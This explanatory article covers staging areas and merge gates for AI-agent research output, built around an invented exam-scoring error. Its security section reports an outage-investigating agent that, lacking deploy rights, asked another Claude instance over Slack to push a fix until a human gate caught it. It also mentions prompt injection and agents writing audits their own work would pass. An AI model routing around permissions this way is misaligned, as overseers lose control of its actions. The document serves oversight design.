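# Staging areas and merge gates that hold AI-generated research until it is vetted

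## What AI-generated research is and what merging it means

AI-generated research is code, data, analysis, proof or written argument that an AI agent produces after a person has set the task. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads files, writes and runs programs, checks the output and picks the next step, often for hours without anyone watching. AI developers already use agents this way in their own work. Anthropic increasingly has its Claude models run experiments, process training data, automate evaluations and write and review code, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

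Agents can produce such material faster than people can check it. One answer is to keep it in a staging area, where people can inspect it but no other work may depend on it, until it passes a merge gate. The gate is a software-enforced rule about which checks and approvals the material needs before it joins the work that others rely on. Material that nobody reviews within a set time expires, meaning the software rejects or deletes it. Programmers developed much of this design for their own code before agents wrote any of it. Most of the measurements also come from programming and apply only partly to research.

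### One night's work

Take an invented case with round numbers. A research group measures how well language models answer exam questions. One evening a researcher asks an agent to find out whether a model's accuracy falls when the questions are in different words. By morning the agent has left four things:

- a code patch, which changes the group's scoring script so that it can read the reworded questions
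- a cleaned dataset of 10,000 questions in both wordings, after the agent threw out 400 duplicates and broken items
- a results table, with 80% accuracy on the original wording and 80% on the new one
- a draft report of six pages, which concludes that rewording makes no difference

Each of these is an artifact, meaning any product of an agent's research that someone can store and reuse. A proof or a trained model would also be an artifact. The four are connected because the agent ran the patched script on the dataset to produce the table, and the report is based on the table.

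The patch mistakenly skips questions that the model left blank instead of counting them as wrong. Nothing crashed, and the table looks reasonable. On the original wording, the model left nothing blank and got 8,000 of 10,000 right, so the reported 80% is correct. On the new wording, it got 7,600 right and left 500 blank. Skipping the blanks gives 7,600 out of 9,500, which is again 80%, but counting them as wrong gives 76%. Accuracy fell by four points, so the report's conclusion is false.

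### Repositories, branches, pull requests and tests

A repository is a collection of files together with a record of every change to them, including who made it, when, and what was there before. A program called a version control system keeps this record, and the best known is Git. Google writes in its book on software engineering that it is hard to imagine a software organisation of more than a few people without such a system. Some companies keep nearly all their code in a single large repository, called a monorepo.

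A branch is a separate line of changes inside a repository. An author can rewrite files on a branch while everyone else still sees the old ones. One branch, usually called main, holds the version that everyone treats as current.

A pull request is a proposed change to a repository. It shows reviewers the old and new text line by line and collects their comments before anyone merges it. If the reviewers are satisfied, a person or program merges it, which makes the change part of the main branch.

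Automated tests are small programs that run the code on inputs with known answers and raise an error when the output differs. Under continuous integration, or CI, a server runs the tests on every pull request, and a team can set its repository to block the merge until the tests pass. Tests catch only the errors somebody thought to test for. In the overnight run, the tests for the scoring script include no blank answers, so the faulty patch passes them all.

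### The trusted line

The trusted line is the body of code, data and findings that people and agents may build on without checking it again. Merging any artifact means moving it into the trusted line. This is easy to picture for a code patch, because the trusted line for code is the main branch and each merge has a timestamp.

The other three artifacts seldom have a merge button, but each has a moment equivalent to merging. The dataset joins the trusted line when it takes over the name that other jobs use to load their data. The results table joins when it enters the record from which colleagues copy numbers for comparison. The report joins when somebody files it among the group's findings, where later reports can cite it without anyone redoing the work. Similarly, a proof joins when it enters a library whose theorems later proofs may use, and a trained model joins when other jobs start to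 load it as the standard version.

A colleague may read, criticize and learn from a draft report in the staging area, but she may not start an experiment that assumes it is true until it is merged. Research groups often don't mark the point at which people may start relying on a result, and a design with a gate has to begin by defining that point.

### The life of an artifact

Between the agent's workspace and the trusted line an artifact passes through a small number of states.

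```
               +-- changes --+
               v             |
produced ---> held ---> under review ---> merged
               |             |
               +------+------+
                      v
             rejected or expired
```

| Transition | What happens | Who may cause it |
|---|---|---|
| produced → held | The artifact leaves the agent's workspace and enters the staging area | The agent, or the program that runs it |
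| held → under review | Automated checks start and a reviewer takes up the artifact | A reviewer or the gate's software; the agent may ask |
| under review → held | The artifact goes back for changes | A reviewer |
| under review → merged | The artifact enters the trusted line | The gate's software, once the checks pass and the required reviewers approve; never the producing agent alone |
| held or under review → rejected | The artifact leaves the process for good | A reviewer, or the agent if it withdraws its own work |
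| held or under review → expired | The deadline passes without a decision | The timer in the gate's software |

The agent that produces the work can take it only as far as review. Anthropic has built a similar split into Claude Ship, a set of agents for pull requests that it launched in beta. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes one agent, PR Steward, that repairs failing tests, resolves merge conflicts and responds to reviewers' comments but cannot approve or merge changes. Another, Claude Approvals, approves changes under a policy that the team writes, which can reserve some kinds of change for people. When a developer has Claude push a change through, the developer's permissions and the repository's branch rules determine whether Claude may merge it.

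The policy is stored in a file in the repository, so anyone who can merge a change to that file can alter the requirements for every later merge. The file therefore needs a gate at least as strict as the gate on anything it governs.

"Required reviewers" can be software as well as people. The team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sorts its changes by risk, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, which reports on a company post of 15 October 2026. Every change goes through automated tests, a review by several Claude agents and a separate security review. A classifier then assigns a risk level. Low-risk changes, such as documentation, can be merged without human approval, ordinary product changes need one person's approval, and the riskiest need two.

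The last column of the table has to be enforced through permissions, because an agent may not follow instructions. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Clinton, describes an agent that investigates outages. It could write documents, post in company channels and read logs from live systems, but it could not deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it used Slack, the company's chat system, to ask another Claude instance that could write code to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concludes that a company should draw the boundary around access and actions, and that an agent's access includes the other agents it can reach. For the overnight run, barring the agent from merging its own patch is not enough if it can ask another agent to merge it.

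### Why merging is the step that matters

Suppose a reviewer spots the blank-answer mistake while the four artifacts are still in the staging area. She rejects the patch, along with the table and report. She may keep the dataset, since nothing is wrong with it. The mistake wastes one night of computing and some of her morning.

Suppose nobody spots the mistake and all four artifacts merge. The next day, a second agent scores three new models with the patched script, and another takes the 80% figure as its baseline. A colleague reads the report and drops an experiment on wording that she had planned for the spring. When the mistake comes to light a month later, somebody can undo the patch with one command, but they still have to find every score the script has produced since the merge, recompute it and correct whatever cites it. The dropped experiment is worse because it left no trace in any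 repository.

This argument rests on how artifacts depend on one another, not on measurements of how errors spread through research. A numerical comparison of the drawbacks belongs in the discussion of whether to hold artifacts first or merge them first. But the mechanism is hard to dispute, because the trusted line exists so that people and agents can save effort by not checking work again. Clinton's list of threats includes a hostile version, in which an attacker poisons an outside component and an agent accepts it as trusted input.

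Agents also shorten the time between a merge and its first use. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that their automated tests alone check out code (fetch a working copy) about 25 million times a day, or nearly 290 times a second. Most of those checkouts will not need any particular file, but at that rate, one that needs a defective file will soon follow the merge.

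Merging can also introduce errors when every artifact is sound by itself. For example, one agent might remove duplicate exam questions and renumber the rest while another writes an analysis that looks questions up by their old numbers. Both changes could pass their checks, but once they are merged, the analysis could use the wrong questions. @IT reports that the Claude Code team uses a merge queue to prevent similar errors in code. The queue reruns all checks on the latest version of the main branch with the change applied.

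Software has safeguards after the merge that research mostly lacks. New behaviour in Claude Code usually goes to Anthropic's own employees first, behind a switch that the team can turn off at once, and reaches the public in stages, so a bad change can be in main without reaching a customer. A results table has no such delay, because people can act on it as soon as they read it in the trusted line. Evidence that software teams recover easily from bad merges therefore applies less to findings than to code.

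### How much one company merges

*Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, a company post of 13 October 2026, explains why Anthropic moved its monorepo from Git to Scion, its own version control system. The monorepo averaged about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*. GitLab (2026), which sells repository hosting, gives the same two numbers, and Anthropic describes the growth as "more than tenfold".

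Thirty thousand merges a day is about one every three seconds. Reading each change for five minutes would take 2,500 hours a day, the full working day of more than 300 people. A merge queue that locks the whole repository does not work when thousands of changes merge in parallel, so for its monorepo Anthropic relies heavily on automated tests after the merge and before deployment.

Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, according to Clinton, who adds that an internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that staff talk to in Slack, merges more than half of all code. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that Claude Tag lands 65% of that team's product engineering pull requests.

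Newer figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which the company filed on 26 October. According to press accounts of the prospectus, Claude made more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

All of these figures are Anthropic's own counts, and Anthropic sells the product they make look good. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole set of changes. The prospectus also warns that no third party has independently verified several of the company's operating metrics. Definitions vary between publications, too. Anthropic's earlier post, *Understand Claude Code’s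 impact with contribution metrics*, put the share of code written "with Claude Code assistance" at 70–90%, which is a looser claim than saying Claude wrote it. Clinton says engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, far below the 45 times given elsewhere. He gives no date for his figure, which may be older or may count something else. There is little doubt that output has risen, but the exact multiples are not reliable.

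Anthropic is probably also an extreme case. Across GitLab's customers, code pushes (uploads of changes to a repository) rose by 50% over the past year and runs of automated checks by 40%, which is fast growth but far less than tenfold. @IT reports that Anthropic expects other companies to face the same scaling problems within six to twelve months.

The larger problem for research is that merge counts don't separate findings from other changes. A merged change may be a new training method or a corrected comma in the documentation, so the 30,000 merges don't show how many findings entered the trusted line that day. Anthropic does have a separate measure for research, and says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure is a share of the work, so it doesn't measure how many datasets, tables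 and reports the work produced, or how many of them anyone checked before others used them.

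## Staging areas for code, documents, data and compute

A staging area for research is a place that meets three conditions:

- inspection: an artifact persists there after the agent has finished, and people can open and examine it
- independence: nothing in the trusted line depends on the artifact
- exit: only a named act, such as a merge, moves the artifact out, and the act leaves a record

One artifact depends on another if someone would have to redo or recheck the first after learning that the second was wrong. For example, the overnight report on exam questions depends on its results table. Held work may depend on trusted work, and nearly always does, but under the independence condition trusted work may not depend on held work.

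Independence can be checked on a graph with an arrow from every artifact to each of its direct inputs. It holds if no chain of arrows leads from a trusted artifact to a held one. If everything is either trusted or held, any such chain must include an arrow that goes directly from a trusted artifact to a held one. Software therefore only needs to check an artifact's direct inputs when the artifact merges, and refuse the merge if any of them would remain in the staging area. The check is reliable only if the arrows are recorded completely and accurately.

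Many places where groups keep unfinished work fail one of the conditions. A temporary folder fails the inspection condition if the software wipes it when the job ends. A shared spreadsheet with "preliminary" in the heading fails the independence condition because a colleague's script reads the numbers but not the heading.

### Sandboxes, drafts, embargoes and test deployments

A sandbox limits what a running program can do, such as which files it can open and which machines it can contact. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, argues that research agents should run in one because a reckless agent can permanently damage a researcher's computer. His software package, vaibify, keeps agents inside Docker containers, which are sealed-off environments on the same machine. Even a perfect sandbox would not have stopped the overnight agent from reporting a false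 80%, because a sandbox only controls the program while it runs. A staging area controls what people and other programs can do with the output afterwards.

A draft is an unfinished text, but a staging area also holds finished work awaiting vetting. Some unfinished work is already in the trusted line, such as a working paper that a field has cited for years.

An embargo keeps finished work from the public until a set date. When a journal sends reporters a paper a few days early, reviewers have already approved it, and it comes out on the scheduled date. Work in a staging area, by contrast, never merges just because time has passed.

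A test deployment is a running copy of a system that ordinary users can't reach. Software companies call this a "staging environment", which is easily confused with a staging area. Clinton describes the one at Anthropic, where outside testers attack major launches and scanning tools probe the running services for faults. In his account, this testing comes after code review, so a change can be in the main branch, with other work already building on it, before testing ends. That fails the independence condition, although it is a good way to find bugs.

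### Branches, forks and quarantined repositories

Teams can hold code and documents in a branch, a fork or a quarantined repository. A fork is a full copy of a repository that is controlled by someone else. Outside contributors use forks when they don't have permission to write to the original. A quarantined repository is kept separate, so that trusted work cannot read it or import (load) code or data from it. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though a team can make any of the three stricter or looser.

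| | Who can read it | Who can import from it | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | Everyone who can read the repository | Any job that can fetch the repository and names the branch | Everyone with write access, unless a rule protects the branch |
| Fork | Everyone the fork's owner admits, often the public | Any job that can read the fork and has its address | The fork's owner and invited collaborators |
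| Quarantined repository | Reviewers and the agents that produce held work | Other held jobs only | The agents that produce held work |

A branch keeps unvetted code separate only as long as people choose not to use it. Anyone with a copy of the repository can switch to the branch with one command, so a colleague in a hurry could score her model with the patched script and paste the number into the shared results without any software stopping her. A fork is a little more separate, but one line in a configuration file is enough to import code from it.

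A quarantined repository relies on credentials instead. The machines that run trusted work have no key to it, so a trusted script importing from it stops with an error. Quarantined code can still read trusted code, because nobody could test the patch without the rest of the scoring code. Only the gate's software can both read the quarantined repository and write to the trusted line. When it merges an artifact, it should copy the exact version that the reviewers approved, because an agent could otherwise edit the artifact between the approval and the copy. The software can identify the approved version by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the contents change.

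Separate repositories are inconvenient because reviewers work in two places and somebody has to keep bringing held work up to date with the main branch. The barrier also stops only programs, since a person who can read both repositories can copy held work by hand.

### Drivers in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a staging tree for drivers, the programs that let a computer use a piece of hardware. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who still maintains the tree, explained in a mailing-list post, *The Linux Staging tree, what it is and is not* (Greg KH, 2009), that with few exceptions it takes only stand-alone drivers and filesystems, meaning those that need no changes elsewhere in the kernel. A broken one can therefore be removed with little repair to the rest, even though the tree is a folder inside the kernel's main source code, which at first sight breaks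 the independence condition.

Users may load a staging driver, but according to the 2009 post, the kernel then prints a warning that the driver's quality is unknown and sets a flag, TAINT_CRAP, that appears in any later crash report. Most kernel developers had said they would not work on bugs from a system with that flag. Research groups could use a similar flag. If every number that a script computed from held data carried one, and the flag stayed with the number when it was copied into another table, colleagues could explore held results without mistaking them for trusted ones.

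Getting a driver into the Linux kernel's staging area is easier than getting it accepted into the kernel proper. According to *How the development process works*, part of the kernel documentation, a staging driver should compile and come with a TODO file listing the work needed before acceptance and the people to contact. Maintainers eventually remove code that isn't progressing regularly. A September 2026 copy of the documentation still has these rules and the warning that distributors, who package Linux for users, are reluctant to enable staging drivers.

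The Linux kernel also offers a case close to a quarantined repository. In April 2026 the developer Jakub Kicinski moved the kernel's amateur-radio code to a separate repository and promised to take it back if someone cleans it up and reworks it there. He wrote that the code had long attracted bugs and that nobody had volunteered to help with an influx of AI-generated bug reports. The new repository is public and anyone may build from it, so the move keeps the code away from the kernel's maintainers more than from users. Kicinski also left minimal stub headers (short files of definitions) in the kernel, perhaps because other kernel code still referred to them. If so, this suggests that code is hard to quarantine once other code depends on it.

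### Quarantine at a package registry

The Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which Python programmers install one another's code, can quarantine a project that looks malicious. Under the Python Packaging User Guide's current *Project Status Markers*, a registry must refuse new uploads to a quarantined project and not offer any of its files for download. On PyPI, only an administrator can lift the quarantine, according to the Python Enhancement Proposals, the design documents for changes to Python and its tools.

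This is strict on independence and exit but weak on inspection, since outside experts can't get the files either. PyPI (2024) considered an interface that would have let approved observers download quarantined files for study, though not with the ordinary install command. The developer in charge dropped the idea because the registry first had to decide how to identify and authorize the interface's users. That caution is justified for malware but not for a draft report on exam questions, and if a research group locked its held artifacts as tightly, nobody could review them.

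Registry quarantine also starts late. PyPI publishes a package first and quarantines it only if it comes under suspicion, and by then people may have installed it. Quarantine stops further downloads but doesn't remove installed copies.

### Wikipedia's drafts

Wikipedia has a draft space for new articles. According to the July 2025 version of its help page, *Help:DRAFT*, anyone can create, read and edit a draft, even without an account. Several rules keep the encyclopedia from depending on drafts. Editors disable a draft's category links so that it doesn't appear in lists of published articles. When an editor moves a published article back to draft, the old address would normally redirect readers to the draft, so the editor asks for the redirect to be deleted. Most search engines, including Google, don't index drafts.

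To publish a draft, an editor moves it to a title without the prefix "Draft:". Wikipedia records the move, but almost anyone can make it, since the account only has to be at least four days old and have ten edits. Review by another editor is optional in most cases. Wikipedia's staging area is therefore a sound place to hold text, but it requires little before that text is published.

The July 2025 page listed machine-generated text, including language model output, among the common reasons for moving an article to draft. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that English Wikipedia's editors agreed in March 2026 to ban model-generated content in new and existing articles. Editors may still have a model suggest refinements to their own writing. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* adds that checked machine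 translations remain acceptable, and that since August 2025 administrators have been able to delete obvious, unchecked machine text without the usual seven-day discussion.

Someone must therefore now rewrite a machine-written draft before it can become an article, however good a reviewer thinks it is. Wikipedia now rejects this material instead of holding it, which spares editors much of the work of checking it. A research group that wants to use its agents' findings can't reject them outright.

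### A machine-written paper that its makers withdrew

In 2025 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI entered three papers by its research agent, The AI Scientist-v2, in the peer review of a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Sakana AI says in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the conference's leadership and the workshop's organizers cooperated fully. R&D World (2025) reports that the workshop had 43 submissions and that reviewers knew some might be machine-written but not which ones. One of the three papers received an average score of 6.33, just above the acceptance threshold, and the company then withdrew it as planned (The Decoder, *AI-generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal*).

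The agreement separated review from merging. Acceptance normally puts a paper into the workshop's record, where other researchers can cite it as reviewed work. Here the parties agreed before review began that the paper would not enter the record even if accepted, so a mistaken acceptance could not harm the record. Sakana AI posted the paper and its files on GitHub, where anyone could inspect or cite them, though not as part of the workshop's record.

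One acceptance out of three, at a workshop with a lower bar than the main conference, is weak evidence about the quality of machine-written research. The arrangement is more useful for testing a gate. A group can submit artifacts to its normal review, having agreed never to merge them, and see which ones pass. Anthropic tests its reviewing agents in a similar way, according to Clinton, whose team tries to get malicious changes past them.

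### Write-audit-publish for data

Data needs different tools from code, because tables can be too large to copy for every experiment and programs read them continuously. In a routine called write-audit-publish, data engineers write new data to an isolated branch, test it there, and then make it visible to everyone else in one final step. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that follows this pattern, though it doesn't use the name. The system runs inside a lakehouse, which keeps tables as files in cloud storage and has a catalog that records which files make up the current version of each table.

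For the exam questions, the routine would go like this:

1. The agent opens a data branch. The software creates a new pointer to the current version of all the tables and copies no data.
2. The agent writes the cleaned questions and the results table on the branch. New rows go into new files. The main version still points to the old files, so colleagues see no change.
3. A program audits the branch. It checks that 10,400 original questions minus 400 removed leaves 10,000, that every question has both wordings, and that right and wrong answers add up to the number of questions.
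4. If the audit passes and a reviewer approves, a merge updates the catalog so that the main version points to the new files.

The audit would stop this run. On the new wording, the 7,600 right and 1,900 wrong answers add up to only 9,500, because the patched script skipped the 500 blanks. A check on the totals catches an error that the code tests missed, but only if someone has written that check.

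Publishing in a single step prevents half-finished updates. Suppose the new questions reached the main version and the job crashed before it replaced the old results. Colleagues would see scores for questions that no longer exist, even though each table would be valid by itself. GitLake opens a temporary branch for every run and merges it only if the whole run succeeds. If the run fails, the branch stays open so that people can work out what went wrong, which meets the inspection condition.

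#### Who writes the audit

An agent that wrote its own audit could write one that its work would pass. In *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2025), the human engineer who asks the agent for a repair also writes the audit, a program called a verifier that examines a branch and returns yes or no. The platform runs the verifier independently of the agent, and an engineer supervises the merge. Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, point out that taking away an agent's permission to merge into the main version makes human review unavoidable.

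Tagliabue and Greco also tested this by deliberately breaking a data pipeline with a mismatch between two Python packages and asking agents built on various models to repair it. Success varied greatly between models. When an agent failed, as one based on GPT-5-mini did, they saw no disruption or unsafe behaviour in the lakehouse. They call this a demonstration of feasibility and publish no success rates. The test supports the claim that failed work stays on its branch, but it doesn't cover the more worrying case where a wrong repair passes the verifier and looks fine to the engineer. On that case, they claim only that agents can't push silent bugs any more than humans can.

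#### A way around the branch

Sheng and colleagues found a flaw in their own design by describing its rules in Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model for states its designer meant to rule out. In the case Alloy found, a run fails partway and leaves its branch open with one table updated and the others not. A second agent starts a new branch from that point, does some work and merges it into the main version. The merge brings over every change in the branch's history that the main version lacks, so the half-finished update goes in along with the agent's own work.

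The second agent's work depended on a held artifact that nobody had approved. Forbidding branches that start from other branches would prevent this, but Sheng and colleagues are reluctant to do so because an agent that starts from a failed run can fix the broken step without repeating the earlier ones. They leave the problem to future work. A gate could instead show reviewers everything a merge would bring in, including what the agent inherited, and refuse any branch whose history contains a failed run. Reviewers would have more to check, but they need to see all of it for their approval to cover everything that merges.

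#### Answers from unmerged data

Sheng and colleagues report that Bauplan, the company behind GitLake, creates hundreds of thousands of data branches a week, 95% of them in about 80 milliseconds or less. They also report about ten merge conflicts per 100,000 attempts. These are a vendor's figures, and they aren't quite consistent, because the same paper also gives "hundreds of thousands" as the total number of branches to date. The figures don't show how many branches a person reviewed, and Sheng and colleagues predict that verification will soon be the bottleneck.

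*Querying Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Tagliabue, 2026) proposes letting people query unmerged branches. It starts with a business user who asks a question about a table but can't tell which of its several current versions to use. Its subtitle refers to supervaluationism, the philosophical theory that a vague statement is true if it is true under every way of making it precise. By the same logic, an answer is reliable if every current version of the table gives it.

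Whether this breaks the independence condition depends on which versions count. Suppose one branch skips blank answers and another counts them as wrong. Both give 80% on the original wording, but they give different results on whether rewording lowers accuracy, and the user should see that difference. If the main version is among those that give the same result, the answer doesn't depend on the held branches, because it would stand even if all of them were rejected. If the table exists only on held branches, their results may match only because they share a mistake, and anyone who uses the answer is relying on unvetted data.

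### Airlocks around health data

Researchers using secure health-data environments analyse patient records on a remote system and can't download anything themselves. To publish a table, a researcher submits it to the airlock, a holding area for outgoing files. A checker looks for anything that could identify a patient, then releases the file or sends it back. A table that counts three people over 90 with a rare disease in one small town would go back, because neighbours might recognize them. Many environments set a minimum count, which the researcher can try to meet by merging the town with its county before resubmitting the table.

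An airlock meets the conditions for a staging area. The file persists, the checker can read it, nobody outside can build on it, and it can leave only through a recorded release. But checkers look for disclosure, not errors. The overnight agent's table would pass because it contains no patient data, and the same scoring mistake in a table about patients would also get through. An organization that already runs an airlock has most of the technical parts of a staging area but still needs a separate review of whether the results are right.

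Trained models are harder to clear than tables. A checker can read every cell of a table, but a model may have memorized individual records that no one can see by opening the file.

### Credentials, storage and networks for held jobs

A job is a program that runs on a group's machines, such as the one that scored the exam questions overnight. If it runs with the researcher's own credentials, it can write wherever she can, including the trusted line, and then the staging area is only a convention. Held jobs therefore need identities of their own, with storage to match. One workable set of permissions for the overnight run is:

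| Identity | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| The overnight agent's job | The trusted data and code it needs; its own held folder | Its own held folder |
| Reviewers and checking programs | The trusted line; held folders | Comments and decisions |
| The gate's software | The trusted line; approved artifacts | The trusted line |
| Other people's trusted jobs | The trusted line | Their own output folders |

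The last row enforces independence. A trusted job can't pick up the new results table by accident because it has no permission to open the folder. If the agent had trained a model, the held model should likewise run at a separate address that trusted jobs can't call.

Network access also matters because a program that can reach the open internet can publish its output there. A network allowlist names the destinations a machine may contact and blocks the rest. Clinton describes how Anthropic moved its engineers' coding from laptops to remote virtual machines and put an allowlist on the agents' outgoing traffic. His concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. With the allowlist, an agent that follows such instructions can send data only to a small set of services that the company monitors. He notes that companies used remote machines mainly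 to protect their intellectual property before they started using them to contain agents.

These machines are for everyday programming, and Clinton doesn't present them as a staging area for research or say how many attempts the allowlist has blocked. But the method also applies to research, since an agent on such a machine couldn't post its draft report to a public website or upload a model to an outside server unless those destinations were on the allowlist.

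Agents can still pass on work or findings through services they are permitted to use. The outage agent that asked another Claude to push its fix did so over Slack, which it was allowed to use. Agents at Anthropic now routinely talk to one another there. Clinton's team gives each agent a single-purpose identity with minimal permissions and logs every message and tool call. The logs help the team trace a leak afterwards but don't prevent it. If an agent types "rewording makes no difference" into a busy channel, the finding has left the staging area even though every permission worked as intended.

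Tagliabue and Greco go further and give jobs no internet access. The platform fetches the data each job declares as input and can restrict which software packages the job loads. This suits jobs that turn one table into another better than it suits a research agent, which may need to look up papers or send questions to a model on another company's servers. A group can download the papers beforehand, but it would have to put the model's address on an allowlist.

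### Hard cases

The check on direct inputs works if everything between a held artifact and the trusted line is itself an artifact, with a status and a record of its inputs. The check can fail when a result passes through something that has neither.

#### A second agent reads a held report

Suppose an agent that plans experiments reads the staged report on rewording and drafts a plan that tests only one wording. If the plan is merged but the report is not, independence breaks because merged work now relies on unmerged work. A reviewer who reads only the plan can't tell if the plan doesn't mention the report. Reading the report is fine, because staging areas are meant for inspection, and so is drafting the plan as long as it stays in the staging area too.

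The remedy is to log the files each agent opens and to treat every held file in the log as an input to whatever the agent produces. This will flag some files that the agent opened but didn't use, which a reviewer can dismiss. The log also has to cover notes that an agent keeps between runs. Otherwise an agent can take notes on a held report on Monday and use them on Thursday in a run whose log doesn't list the report.

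Barnes gives a related example that breaks the exit condition because a change takes effect without a merge. A script in step 2 of a project creates a file that step 8 uses. After the researcher has verified the results, an agent changes the script without telling her, which leaves the result of step 8 out of date. A staging area would hold the agent's edit as a new version, and step 8 would still depend on the old one. Barnes recommends monitoring when each output file appeared, which would reveal the problem but not stop the edit.

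#### A search index ingests it

An index that crawls the staging area makes its own copy of the text. If it serves the draft report's conclusion alongside vetted findings without distinguishing them, material has left staging without a named act, which breaks the exit condition. Independence breaks later, when someone puts the search result into trusted work. Agents make this more likely because they often rely on an index for background. Clinton describes an Anthropic tool that draws on an internal knowledge index to review the security of new projects, and code-review agents that look up past incidents. A held report in such an index could influence the review of other artifacts, or even its own review.

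According to Wikipedia's page on controlling search engine indexing, search engines may ignore the tag the site uses to keep pages out of their results, so the tag is a weak defence. Wikipedia has more control over its own search engine, which can show drafts to anyone who ticks a box for them. A research group can do the same by storing each artifact's status in the index and leaving held material out of results unless the searcher asks for it. It can also deny outside indexers the credentials to read the staging area.

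#### A model trains on held data

Training turns data into a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model can safely stay in the staging area with the data, but it breaks independence if it becomes the group's standard model while the data is still waiting. This breach is harder to repair than the same breach with a table. If reviewers reject a dataset, somebody can delete its rows and recompute any table that used them, but the rows' effect on a finished model can't be reliably isolated, so the safe remedy is to retrain the model without them.

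Inspecting a trained model doesn't reveal which data went into it, so the gate needs a list from the training job of every dataset used, with its exact version. The gate can refuse the model if a held dataset is on the list, and should refuse it if there is no list. The same rules apply to a model trained on another model's answers, because a held model can pass on its mistakes in text that looks like ordinary data.

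#### A person remembers a held result

The colleague who planned a spring experiment on wording reads the held report out of curiosity and remembers that accuracy didn't change. Nothing has left the staging area, so the exit condition still holds. If she drops her experiment because of the report, she has relied on an unvetted finding, but she has added no artifact to the trusted line, which still contains no error. Strictly, independence breaks only when she adds something based on what she remembers to the trusted line, such as a research plan that treats the question as closed. The group can be harmed earlier, because it may never run the experiment that would have exposed the mistake.

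Permission settings cannot stop people from remembering held results they have read. A group can limit who reads these results, but reviewers have to read them, and the person best qualified to review a report on wording often has plans that depend on the answer. The group can also ask people who write trusted work to declare any held results they have seen, which helps with honest lapses but not with deliberate use. Secure health-data environments have the same gap, because a researcher can remember a number even if the airlock stops the file from leaving.

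## Merge gates and the evidence that a result is sound

A merge gate is a rule that turns evidence about an artifact into a decision. The evidence is a set of check results and reviewers' verdicts, all on the same version of the artifact. For code patches, the group that studies exam questions might write the rule like this:

- merge if every test passes, a rerun gives the reported numbers and the required reviewers approve
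- reject if a reviewer finds that the patch is beyond repair
- otherwise, leave the patch in the staging area

Under this rule, a patch with missing evidence stays in the staging area. The rule has to make that explicit because software can easily treat the absence of a failure as a success. For example, a test program that finds no tests to run may report zero failures. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, describe a workflow that guards against this. If a replay of their build script ends in an error, they must record the replay as invalid, not as "no difference found". A rate with a denominator of zero stays undefined rather than becoming 100%.

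Zhou and Yu's workflow also has a gate that scans files for protected information before they cross a boundary. A person can override a block but must log the reason and the role of whoever released the file. An override without a log entry is treated as if it never happened. Zhou and Yu concede that a gate stops only what its rules recognize. They can count every block and override, but not the protected information that the gate misses.

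Writing the rule before anyone sees the results makes it harder to bend. In the project that Zhou and Yu observed, a study of provincial funding guidelines, the team fixed a test in advance and ran it on years of data they had never read. The claim failed the test, so the team halted the project, as the rule required, and withdrew the claim. This is one case in one laboratory, and the observers were studying themselves. It shows that such a rule can bind the people who wrote it, but Zhou and Yu don't claim that the rule improved the research.

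### Three questions

The evidence at a gate has to show whether the artifact runs, whether it supports the claim made for it, and whether that claim is worth building on.

The overnight patch runs without an error, but the report built on it does not support its claim because the script skipped the blank answers. If the agent had counted the blanks and reported the four-point drop, the third question would still be open, because the exam questions might be too easy for the group to learn anything about harder ones, or other researchers might have published the same drop years ago.

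| Evidence | Does it run? | Does it show what it claims? | Is it worth building on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes, on the inputs they cover | Only for mistakes that somebody thought to test for | No |
| Rerun | Yes | It ties the numbers to the code and data, but repeats any mistake in them | No |
| Proof checker | Yes, for a formal proof | Yes for the formal statement, no for the written one | No |
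| Human judgement | Yes, but a machine is faster | Yes, though people make mistakes | Yes, though experts may disagree |

### Tests and reruns

Barnes recommends testing the tests by breaking the code on purpose, such as by changing a "less than" sign to a "greater than" sign, and seeing whether any test fails. Programmers call this mutation testing, though he prefers the name falsification testing. If someone in the exam group had changed the original scoring script to skip blanks, every test would still have passed. The group would then have learned, before an agent touched the script, that it needed a test with a blank answer.

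Barnes thinks testing with deliberate faults matters most when one agent writes the code, writes the tests and judges those tests. Software can generate the faults, and he cites an analysis in which language models imitated real bugs better than older tools did. The results need interpretation because some changes to the code leave its output correct, so no test should fail.

A rerun executes the agent's code again on the same data, preferably on another machine. If it gives 80% for both wordings, the agent didn't invent or mistype the numbers. But the patched script will skip the same 500 blanks every time. The group would learn more if someone wrote a new scoring script from the report's description, because that person would have to decide how to handle the blanks.

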